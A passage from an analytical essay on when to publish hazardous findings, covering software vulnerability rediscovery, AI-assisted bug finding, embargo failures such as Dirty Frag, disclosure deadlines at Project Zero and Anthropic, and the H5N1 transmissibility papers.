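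The chance of rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are. When a program has only a few, searchers keep finding the same ones, and each fix removes a good part of what attackers could use. Rediscovery is rare when the supply is practically endless, and a fix then leaves attackers with plenty of other flaws. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that the supply shrinks as flaws are fixed. He took the programs with the most entries in a May 2003 copy of ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. After he discarded flaws with missing or impossible dates, 1,391 remained.

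For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, Rescorla found no significant fall in the number of flaws discovered per quarter as the system aged. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. The data might also fit a slow decline, since his fitted lines sloped downwards for three of the four systems and for all four year groups, although most of the slopes were too uncertain to mean much.

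Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found such a decline in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security and regularly audit their code. Rescorla had dated flaws from lists of affected versions, but Ozment and Schechter searched the source code archive to find when each flaw had entered. They traced 62 per cent of the reported flaws to code older than the first release they studied, and reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time. The old flaws still had a median life of at least 2.6 years. So the supply of flaws can shrink, but it shrank slowly even in OpenBSD.

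*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, was one of two studies in 2017 that directly measured how often different people find the same flaw. They searched records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for flaws that more than one person had reported. They estimated that people independently find 15 to 20 per cent of flaws at least twice within a year. For Android, the share reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

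Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, arrived at a much lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They used data from a private group of exploit developers on about 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for flaws the vendors had not known about. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody disclosed them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile.

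The gap comes mostly from what the two teams could see. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws reported to vendors, in popular programs that many researchers were searching at once, often with the same tools. The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to look where others did not. Ablon and Bogart could also detect a rediscovery only when somebody made it public. If a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and used it quietly, the flaw still counted as undiscovered. A researcher should probably start from the higher figure for a flaw found in a popular browser with a common tool, and from the lower figure for an obscure flaw that took months to find.

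The chance that somebody will eventually find a flaw is also higher than the annual rate. If 5.7 per cent a year held steady, outsiders would find 44 per cent of flaws within ten years. Under Rescorla's inequality, reporting would then be justified if secret attacks did 1.25 times as much damage as public ones. Over a single year, they would need to do more than sixteen times as much.

### Duplicate finds with AI

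AI tools that search code for flaws have appeared since those studies. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and use software flaws, still cites the estimate of 5.7 per cent a year and concludes that nobody knows whether the supply of flaws runs out. But maintainers now see far more duplicate reports.

Willy Tarreau, a Linux maintainer, wrote in March 2026 that the project's private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that most were valid, but that many people were sending the same ones. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) attributes the duplicates to researchers running similar AI tools on the same code.

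The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI to treat it as public. A draft explained that several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. It also asked reporters not to publish a working demonstration, only to mention that they had one. The maintainers thus assumed that some attackers already knew about the flaw, but not that every attacker could exploit it.

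In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Since ten honest researchers had already found the flaw, he asked how many others had found it and kept quiet.

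Whether attackers already know about a flaw depends on how common they are among the people searching. Suppose there is one silent attacker for every twenty honest finders, and all of them search independently. An attacker then has about a 5 per cent chance of knowing about a flaw with one report, but a 42 per cent chance of knowing about a flaw with eleven. The ratio is a guess, but the comparison shows why many duplicate reports are a good reason to hurry. A researcher who sees no duplicates has less reason to assume that attackers know.

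Anand's story and the Linux complaints don't give a rediscovery rate, because they leave out the flaws that only one person found. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested rediscovery under controlled conditions. They took six flaws that they linked to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and gave three other models the exact files containing the flaws, without saying what was wrong. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the right one. Four of those found the same flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and the other two found the same flaw in the video software FFmpeg. No model found any of the other four flaws.

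David and Gervais gave each model at most fifteen minutes per stage, and the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 has an identifier from May 2025. Newer systems with more time would probably do better, but their results should still be uneven. One flaw was plain enough for two different models to find, while every attempt to find others failed, even with the right file open. Similarly, in August 2026, the security company AISLE's own system found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE has a product to promote, but curl's maintainers decided which flaws were real. So a flaw found with AI may be common knowledge or nearly as private as before, depending on how hard it was to find and how unusual the tool was.

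More searching has not yet exhausted the supply of vulnerabilities. TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000, up from about 500 for several years. This rise would occur whether the supply is endless or new tools are quickly exhausting it, and only later releases can show which.

Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, cites the Zero Day Clock project's finding that, by July 2026, more than four in five exploits detected in real attacks targeted flaws that were still unknown or undisclosed. This gives Tomlinson less support than it seems to, because it covers only flaws that attackers used. Suppose researchers find 1,000 flaws, and attackers were already using eight of them and start using two more after publication. Attackers would have known four-fifths of the exploited flaws beforehand, but less than 1 per cent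 of the flaws the researchers found. Geenens argues more persuasively that a secret flaw loses value when others are likely to find it, which gives attackers a reason to use it sooner.

### The Dirty Frag embargo

The best-known failure of secrecy in 2026 is a poor example of rediscovery. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two related Linux flaws on 29 and 30 April that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Kim also sent patches to a public mailing list for Linux developers. On 7 May he gave the details to the private list where Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, coordinate their fixes. The distributions were to keep the details secret until 12 May, but an outsider published an exploit for one of the flaws on 7 May, before they had fixes ready.

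The Decoder, following Anand, describes the outsiders as having discovered the flaw independently. One of them, a researcher who calls himself SiCk, disputes this. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), he explains that he built his exploit from the fix, which was already public, and that he knew nothing of the embargo. He speaks only for his own exploit, but by his account the fix exposed the flaw. James (2026), a Gentoo developer, thanked him for correcting the record and added that the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

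Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did, according to a timeline by Reconix. Chen told the maintainers rather than the public, so the report did no harm, but the rediscovery suggests that an attacker could also have found the flaw that week.

The leak also led to a larger release. Once an exploit for one flaw was out, Kim and the distributions agreed that he should publish everything, including the other flaw, which had no kernel fix yet. Their reason was that owners could protect themselves by switching off the affected parts of the system, and had to know which parts those were. But attackers' knowledge of one flaw was no evidence that they knew the other, and the argument that attackers already know something has to be true of each thing a publication reveals.

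Even experts can struggle to tell a rediscovery from a copy. When a security group published a variant of Dirty Frag later in May, a participant in the discussion that Obenour (2026) quotes suspected that the group had drawn on an earlier public posting. He had asked the group and got no reply. Counts of duplicates that rely on finders' own accounts will therefore include some copies and overstate how often attackers would have found a flaw on their own.

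### "Someone else will publish it"

Attackers may also get the knowledge from another researcher's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe, as described above, want researchers to disregard this possibility and choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. If researchers publish because they expect somebody else to, their expectation can cause the publication they predicted.

Two master's students at Brown University acted on this prediction in 2019, while OpenAI was holding back the full version of GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students built and published a copy to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that partial release was therefore futile. Their success was good evidence that capable students could rebuild the model. But publishing the copy also made it available to people who could not have rebuilt it themselves, which helped make partial release futile.

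A researcher might answer that a rule for the whole field is useless unless the field follows it. If one laboratory withholds a finding and a rival publishes it a month later, attackers learn it anyway, and the rival gets the credit and perhaps the next grant.

The objection that a rival would publish anyway is correct about the incentives, but it usually understates what holding back achieves. Rivals do not always publish. If there is a 0.7 chance that one will, and publication would cause 100 units of net harm, holding back prevents 30 units on average. Holding back also buys time when a rival does publish. A month's delay helps a lot if defenders can finish a repair in that time, but it doesn't help if no repair is possible. Before relying on this objection, a researcher should ask how soon the other paper is likely to appear and what defenders could do in the meantime.

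Research communities can also separate credit from publication, so that a researcher who withholds a finding while others publish loses less. One method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The researcher publishes the hash at once and the document later, and anyone can then check that the two match, which shows that the finding existed on the earlier date. Anthropic did this with some of the exploits it attributed to Mythos. Until the document is published, outsiders must take such claims on trust, and David and Gervais had to leave these exploits out of their experiment because nobody could inspect them.

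### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody cares about credit and every group wants to reduce harm, a dangerous finding may still get out. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of the team think the result is too dangerous to publish, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

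The problem arises whenever several people can each take an action alone and nobody can undo it. Each one judges whether the action would do good, and some judge wrongly. The most optimistic person ends up making the decision, and the more people there are, the more likely that person is to be wrong. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction and pay too much.

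Suppose that publication is harmful, and that each group with the finding independently has a 0.1 chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all *n* groups hold back is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.41 for five groups and 0.65 for ten. To keep the risk for ten groups down to 0.1, each group's chance of error would have to be about 0.01.

The assumption that groups err independently may not hold, because groups in one field read the same papers and may share the same mistaken estimate. If they all erred together, the chance of publication would stay at 0.1 however many groups there were. Real cases probably fall between fully independent and fully shared errors.

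The curse is also more dangerous for some findings than for others. If a dozen people can use the same AI tool to find a flaw, attackers may well have found it too, so publishing it tells them less. The worst case is a finding that ten well-equipped laboratories could make but no attacker could, because any of the ten might publish it and it would be new to every attacker.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should reduce the chance that they act alone on their own judgement. They can talk to the others before deciding, defer to a vote or an agreed authority, or treat the others' silence as evidence. If nine competent groups have the same result and none has published, the tenth should suspect that it has missed something. The table compares three rules for five groups, each of which misjudges a harmful or a useful finding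 with probability 0.1.

| Rule | A harmful finding gets out | A useful finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every group a veto therefore creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group then decides. A majority vote works far better than letting any one group decide, but only if the groups' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same bad estimate, they will all make the same mistake when they vote.

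Voting also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. The groups have to know about one another and share the finding to discuss it, so more people could leak it. Discussion takes time, which matters if attackers are close to the same discovery. A group may also withhold something useful because it mistakes the others' silence for a decision not to publish, when they have not made the discovery.

The voters may also have interests of their own. Lockmakers would probably have voted against publishing Blaze's finding about master keys, and their customers, who bore the risk of burglary, would not have had a vote. Deferring to the majority is reasonable only if the people at risk have some say in the decision.

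## Software vulnerabilities and the speed of repair

Software vendors have much the same reasons as lockmakers to keep quiet about a flaw, since news of it takes up staff time and worries customers. Unlike lockmakers, they can send a repair to every customer at little cost, so software is probably where publishing weaknesses is most likely to help defenders more than attackers.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and silence

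Supporters of full disclosure do not trust vendors to act in private. A company that alone knows about a flaw can delay the repair, because its customers bear the risk and do not know to complain. Publishing the full details removes that option and lets customers protect themselves before a patch exists, for instance by switching off the affected feature. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who study information systems, wrote in an article for LSE Business Review that quiet reporting, without public pressure, may hide how urgent a repair is.

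Supporters of coordinated disclosure answer that most owners can do little until they have a patch, so if a flaw is published immediately, attackers can exploit it until it is repaired. They agree that vendors need pressure, but think a deadline provides enough. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, which for years gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and published the details of any flaw still unfixed by then. Willis (2020), a member of the team, reported that vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it found within the deadline, and that they had become considerably faster at fixing serious flaws over five years. Nobody knows how many they would have fixed without a deadline, but Project Zero rarely had to publish an unfixed flaw, which suggests that vendors took the deadline seriously.

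Rescorla's case for silence, described above, is that a finder should keep quiet about a flaw unless somebody else is likely to find it. A milder version is to say nothing until every user has installed the fix, which Ransbotham and Mitra call ideal but impossible. Nobody can cleanly separate the people who should know from those who shouldn't, and a secret is hard to keep once it has been shared. Fixes also take a long time to reach every machine, and some attackers may already know about the flaw.

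An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret argues that spying through it protects the public better than repairing it would. Counts of attacks on companies cannot settle whether this is true, because they do not measure what the agency learns.

### Existence, details and working code

A researcher who finds a flaw can announce that it exists, explain how it works, or publish working exploit code. People call all three "disclosure", and some who disagree about disclosure are thinking of different kinds of publication.

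In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce only the existence of its findings within about a week of reporting them. According to Willis (2025), each notice would give the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. The team mainly wanted to hurry companies that build other people's code into their own products, which may ship a fix well after the original developer has written it. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025).

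An attacker can learn from such a notice that searching one product would turn up a vulnerability, which makes the notice a small attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. It probably helped few attackers at the time, because it names only a product and the models David and Gervais tested mostly failed even when given the right file. Such notices will become more useful to attackers as search tools improve.

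Technical details help both defenders and attackers more. Other vendors can check whether their products contain the same mistake, and administrators can judge whether they are exposed, but a skilled attacker can use the same details to write an exploit. Working exploit code saves attackers that work, and its defensive uses are narrower. System owners can run it to test whether a protection holds, and security companies use it to write signatures, the patterns that monitoring software uses to recognise attacks.

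Cyentia Institute's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* describes one analyst's change of mind about vulnerability researchers. In 2010 the analyst publicly called them "Narcissistic Vulnerability Pimps", out of annoyance at people who revealed flaws at conferences for fun. The later post says that researchers and vendors now coordinate disclosure fairly well, and that the open question is when, if ever, to release exploit code before a patch.

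### Three studies of attacks

In 2006 Arora, Nandkumar and Telang compared attacks on flaws that were secret, public without a patch, and public with a patch. They used traffic logs from the Honeynet Project, whose members run decoy computers and record what intruders do to them.

On average, flaws with patches drew the most attacks, but the effect of patching depended on whether the flaw was already public. When a vendor patched a public flaw, attacks fell, although they crept up again later. Attacks jumped after a vendor patched an unpublished flaw, then gradually declined. The likely explanation is that the patch revealed the unpublished flaw to attackers but gave them no new information about a public one.

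Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell rapidly after it. This gives some support to full disclosure, since some attackers already knew of the flaws. But researchers can recognise an attack on a secret flaw only after the flaw is published, so the data omit flaws that stayed secret. The timing of publication is also not random. If people tend to publish a flaw when attacks on it peak, attacks will decline afterwards whether or not publication helps. Decoy computers mostly attract intruders who try every machine they can reach, so they provide little evidence about spies who choose their victims.

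In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) analysed 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. They compared flaws that finders had published in full immediately with flaws that had gone through limited (coordinated) disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. However, attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same for both kinds of disclosure.

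Ransbotham and Mitra infer from the earlier end of attacks that full disclosure also made owners protect themselves sooner, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. They therefore do not recommend limited disclosure. Their caution is right, because the same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage. Suppose each disclosure method leads to 100 attacks, with invented figures for the share of machines still open to attack.

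| | Attacks early / late | Machines open early / late | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited disclosure | 30 / 70 | 80% / 20% | 38 |
| Full disclosure, owners react no faster | 70 / 30 | 80% / 20% | 62 |
| Full disclosure, owners react faster | 70 / 30 | 50% / 10% | 38 |

The alerts would look the same in the last two rows, although the attacks in one do more than 1.5 times as much damage as those in the other. To tell the rows apart, one would need to know how many machines were vulnerable at each point, but an alert records only an attempted attack.

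Researchers also choose how to disclose, which creates a selection effect. Some publish at once because the vendor has ignored them or because attackers are already using the flaw, and attacks on such flaws would come early in any case. The monitoring software may also make attacks after full disclosure look faster, since it detects only attacks it has a signature for. If full disclosure helps security companies write the signature sooner, attacks will appear in the logs earlier even if they began no earlier.

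The study found that full disclosure made a bigger difference in periods when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers pick times when defenders are busy. This result has become more important since, because by 2026 people were reporting more flaws every month than in any month the study covered.

Kenna Security, a company that helped businesses decide which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied exploit code rather than disclosure in general. Their earlier analysis covered 473 flaws that attackers had used. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, about a third of flaws had public exploit code before a patch, which gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Few of the attacks were widespread, and only 6 per cent of the exploits were found at more than 1 per cent of organisations.

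Cyentia also compared how fast attacks and repairs spread over 15 months. Defenders were ahead for about 8 of those months when the patch came before the exploit code, but attackers were ahead for 12 when the code came first.

A further analysis in 2021 put the attackers' advantage at 98 days, during which they were using an exploit against more machines than defenders could protect (Help Net Security, *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*). Only 1.3 per cent of all flaws had both public exploit code and recorded attacks, but attackers used these 15 times as often as other flaws and against six times as many companies.

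As with the 960 firms, attacks that seemed to come earlier might only have been detected earlier, an objection Cyentia raised to its own first result. In the 2021 analysis, the researchers found little evidence that releasing code led to earlier detection or made owners patch faster. In the earlier data, owners even took longer to patch when the code came out first. These findings weaken the argument from pressure, at least as it applies to code and to the owners of machines. Pressure may still work on vendors, who have to write the patch.

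The research leaves some doubt that releasing exploit code before a patch is harmful, although Kenna's technology chief, Ed Bellis, said it "should remove any doubt." Researchers who want attention and attackers who want victims may both be drawn to the same flaws in popular programs. Code is also more likely to appear before a patch when the vendor is slow or unwilling to fix the flaw, and that delay gives attackers a long advantage whether or not code is published. About two-thirds of the exploitation that Kenna and Cyentia observed involved flaws with no known public code, partly because many attacks don't require exploit code.

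No vendor would allow a clean test, which would pick flaws at random and release exploit code for half of them. Even so, the evidence against releasing code before a patch is fairly strong. The measured harm is large, and the researchers looked for two of the promised benefits and found neither. The evidence on releasing technical details without code is much weaker and could support either side.

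### How a patch reveals the flaw

Researchers may withhold the details of a flaw until the patch is out, but the patch itself can reveal them. A patch changes the faulty lines of a program, so the differences between the old and new versions point to the flaw. An attacker who compares the two can then target machines that still run the old version. Security people call a flaw at this stage an n-day, meaning that the vendor has known about it for some number of days. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the vendor knows of it or has a fix.

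Arora, Nandkumar and Telang saw attacks jump after patches were released for unpublished flaws, which suggests that attackers were already doing this two decades ago. The work was slow and took skill, so owners could count on having days or weeks to install the patch. Language models have shortened this period. The Decoder reports that Anand, the Cloudflare analyst, used a model to build a working exploit from a set of React security patches in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced people days. Anand has more than ten years in the field, so his result is better evidence of what a skilled attacker can do than of what a beginner can.

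Attackers have since automated the job. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* described a shift towards autonomous attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers found an unprotected server with a system they call exploit_agent. The system ran around the clock, used several language models to work out what newly announced fixes for website software had repaired, and attacked sites that had not installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims. The researchers said they had not seen attackers do all this before without a person approving each step.

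The same account explains why attackers find AI more useful for n-days than for zero-days. A model has to search a whole program to find an unknown flaw, but it can find one that a vendor has just fixed by reading only the vendor's notes and the versions before and after the fix.

Owners have not sped up their repairs to match. Kenna and Cyentia found that organisations took about 22 days to fix flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days to fix those in Linux and in SAP's business software. These figures date from 2021, and some owners will have improved. But 22 days is a long exposure if an attacker needs only an hour. Attackers can learn from a Linux or SAP patch about a flaw that many machines will still have years later.

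Releasing patches is still justified, because without a patch every machine stays open to anyone who finds the flaw. The case for fixing a flaw without announcing it, in the hope that attackers won't notice, is weaker. Attackers who compare versions will find the fix, while owners who haven't heard about it have no reason to hurry to install it. Open-source projects face a further difficulty because they often post a fix publicly before the people who package the software can deliver it, as happened with Dirty Frag.

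### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes an annual report on the break-ins it investigates. It measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean for 2025 at an estimated minus seven days, which means that attackers used the flaws, on average, a week before a patch was released. The figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

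This figure does not show that disclosure has become more dangerous, though people sometimes quote it that way, because an attack that happens before a flaw is disclosed cannot result from the disclosure. A few of the early attacks may have followed an announcement that came out before the patch, but that order is unusual. Kenna and Cyentia found that over 80 per cent of exploited flaws had a patch by the time they entered the public list of vulnerabilities. Most attackers who struck before the patch must therefore have found the flaw themselves or got it from somebody who had. In those cases secrecy protected the attackers, and an earlier report to the vendor would have helped.

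A negative mean time from patch to first attack also does not show that most attacks come before the patch. Suppose that attackers first used one flaw 200 days before its patch and nine others 10 days after theirs. The mean is (−200 + 90) / 10, or minus 11 days, although nine of the ten flaws were first attacked after the patch. The mean alone therefore cannot establish Kutscher's claim that exploitation before a patch is now routine, though the claim may be true. A median would be more informative.

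Like the Zero Day Clock's figure of four in five, the average excludes the great majority of flaws, which nobody has exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that researchers and vendors disclosed 10,740 vulnerabilities in August 2026, while Google counted 141 exploited ones in the first eight months of the year.

Even for the exploited flaws, the date of the first attack doesn't show whether publication helped later attackers. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more began using it after the patch. Publication could not have helped the first two groups, but it may well have helped the other three, so the same flaw can support both sides of the argument.

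Other measures remain above zero. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time until the US agency CISA lists a serious flaw as exploited is 5 days, down from 8.5. The mean is 28.5 days, down from 61, and is higher than the median because a few slow cases pull it up. The Zero Day Clock project's average was under 20 hours in the spring of 2026, although Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* warns that the data may be less relevant than they look. These measures start from different events and include different flaws, so subtracting one from another does not give a meaningful result.

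Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts attribute the increase mainly to attackers who quickly turned high-risk flaws into attacks, rather than to new zero-days, and think AI tools may be making n-days (flaws already disclosed) the easier choice. If they are right, much of the additional harm in 2026 came after disclosure and depended on what the patches and announcements revealed. Kutscher, writing in March 2026, did not think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025.

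### The dispute over the ninety-day embargo

The 90-day embargo was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay secret while the vendor worked on it. Anand argues that this assumption no longer holds, and that attackers no longer need days or weeks to use a patch. In November 2026, two of the most productive finders of flaws changed their rules for similar reasons.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* delayed publication of a vulnerability's details until 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, for example, Project Zero published on day 77. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this rule with a fixed deadline of 90 days after Project Zero reports a vulnerability, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

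For now, the new rule favors vendors that patch quickly. A vendor with a patch on day 47 has until day 90 instead of day 77, but one with a patch on day 83 loses more than three weeks. Once the limit is 30 days, almost everyone will have less time than before.

Silvanovich gives three reasons. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. They can also turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that assuming no delay is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", so the extra 30 days give a false sense of security. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. The third reason concerns convenience rather than safety, but a rule that depends on negotiation does stop working when there are too many reports.

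Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says that it is seeing more rediscovery and that models can now help write fixes as well as find flaws. It keeps its seven-day limit for flaws already under attack.

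The two policies differ over the time after a patch. Anthropic will still wait before it publishes full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. Google's *Expanding Transparency* keeps a similar delay in the company's programme for paying outside researchers. From December 2026, the programme will automatically publish its best-paid reports, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix. These delays would be pointless if all attackers could read patches as easily as Silvanovich assumes, so they make more sense if some attackers still need the explanation. Withholding it also leaves defenders with less information for deciding which patches to install first.

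Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree over whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because it changes the damage a flaw can do but not the chance that attackers will find it. For a single flaw this is largely right. Greater severity increases the harm from keeping the flaw secret and the harm from publishing it unfixed in the same proportion, so the best deadline stays the same. But attackers probably search hardest for the flaws that would be most useful to them. A vendor with a hundred reports and a small staff also has to decide which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter limit for serious flaws gives some guidance that a uniform limit does not.

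Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut to its disclosure deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their methods. They also warned that they would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones reported by others, and that some vendors would stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. Project Zero shortened the deadline in stages because of these objections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys, who thought the objections were fair but said that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

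A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what each side's argument depends on. If vendors would fix 100 flaws on day 90 under a 90-day limit, a 30-day limit would end secrecy 60 days sooner for each, removing 6,000 days of secret exposure in total. But every flaw still unpatched on day 30 would be open to anyone who reads the announcement.

| How vendors respond to a 30-day limit | Days of public exposure without a patch | The shorter limit helps if a secret day does more than |
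|---|---|---|
| 80 fixed by day 30, the rest by day 60 | 600 | 10% of the harm of a public day |
| 40 fixed by day 30, the rest by day 60 | 1,800 | 30% |
| 40 fixed by day 30, the rest by day 90 | 3,600 | 60% |

The harm done by a day of secrecy depends on how often attackers already have the flaw. If they have one secret flaw in twenty, and do as much damage with it as they would with a public one, a secret day does 5 per cent of the harm of a public day. The shorter limit then increases the harm in every row. If they have one in five, it reduces the harm in the first row but not in the others. In practice a public flaw attracts more attackers than a secret one, so attackers would have to know a larger share of embargoed flaws than these figures suggest for the shorter limit to help. The example also favours the shorter limit by assuming that no vendor would have finished a fix before day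 90. The case for 30 days therefore needs both a high rate of rediscovery and vendors who can work faster, and the evidence for the first is better than for the second.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the main worry. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports are recent, so the share should rise, but it is well below the 97.7 per cent that Project Zero recorded when it reported far fewer flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said of Project Zero's new policy that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Josh Bressers, of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, said security teams were well past the point where they could simply patch faster.

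Anthropic says it will send a patch or a workaround with its reports where possible, and will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large number of findings to one project. If the finder supplies a good patch, 30 days may be plenty, though a maintainer still has to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else.

Anthropic has found it hard to keep to a fixed disclosure limit. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that soon would. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Waiting may have been the right choice for users of the affected software. But vendors who see one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to believe in the next, and a shorter limit would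 not bring faster repairs or earlier warnings unless someone enforced it.

Both policies also make exceptions for flaws that nobody can repair in a month. Project Zero gave extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processor chips, and will consider doing so again. Anthropic will negotiate over flaws in software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and over flaws in a shared technical standard, where the standard itself has to change. If the finder of such a flaw published it on day 30, attackers could start work at once, while defenders might have no complete fix for months or years.

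## Pathogen research when countermeasures are slow or missing

Chip makers can at least build a repair into the next generation of chips, but people who defend against a new virus have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, American laboratories identified the virus in April, but vaccination began only in October, when the autumn wave was close to its peak. Even that was quick, because manufacturers make flu vaccine every year and only had to adapt it. Many other viruses have no existing vaccine to adapt, so attackers may have years to use a published finding before a countermeasure is ready.

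### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003, of which 454 were fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors rarely test people with mild infections. But the 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of only about 2.5 per cent. H5N1 has not caused a pandemic because it does not spread readily from person to person.

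In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious in ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use in place of people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. The US government had paid for the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

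Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. The halt lasted about a year and ended shortly before the United States issued new rules, which Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported in February 2013.

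The board changed its advice at the end of March 2012, after seeing revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus, and that the virus spread less easily than ordinary human flu. Board members had also heard, partly in private, how the findings might help people who monitor the virus. They concluded that the papers did not appear to enable misuse immediately. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

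Asking whether a finding could be misused immediately is a weak test, because nobody can withdraw it once it is published. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper, so a decision to publish should also consider who could use the finding later. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained afterwards that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

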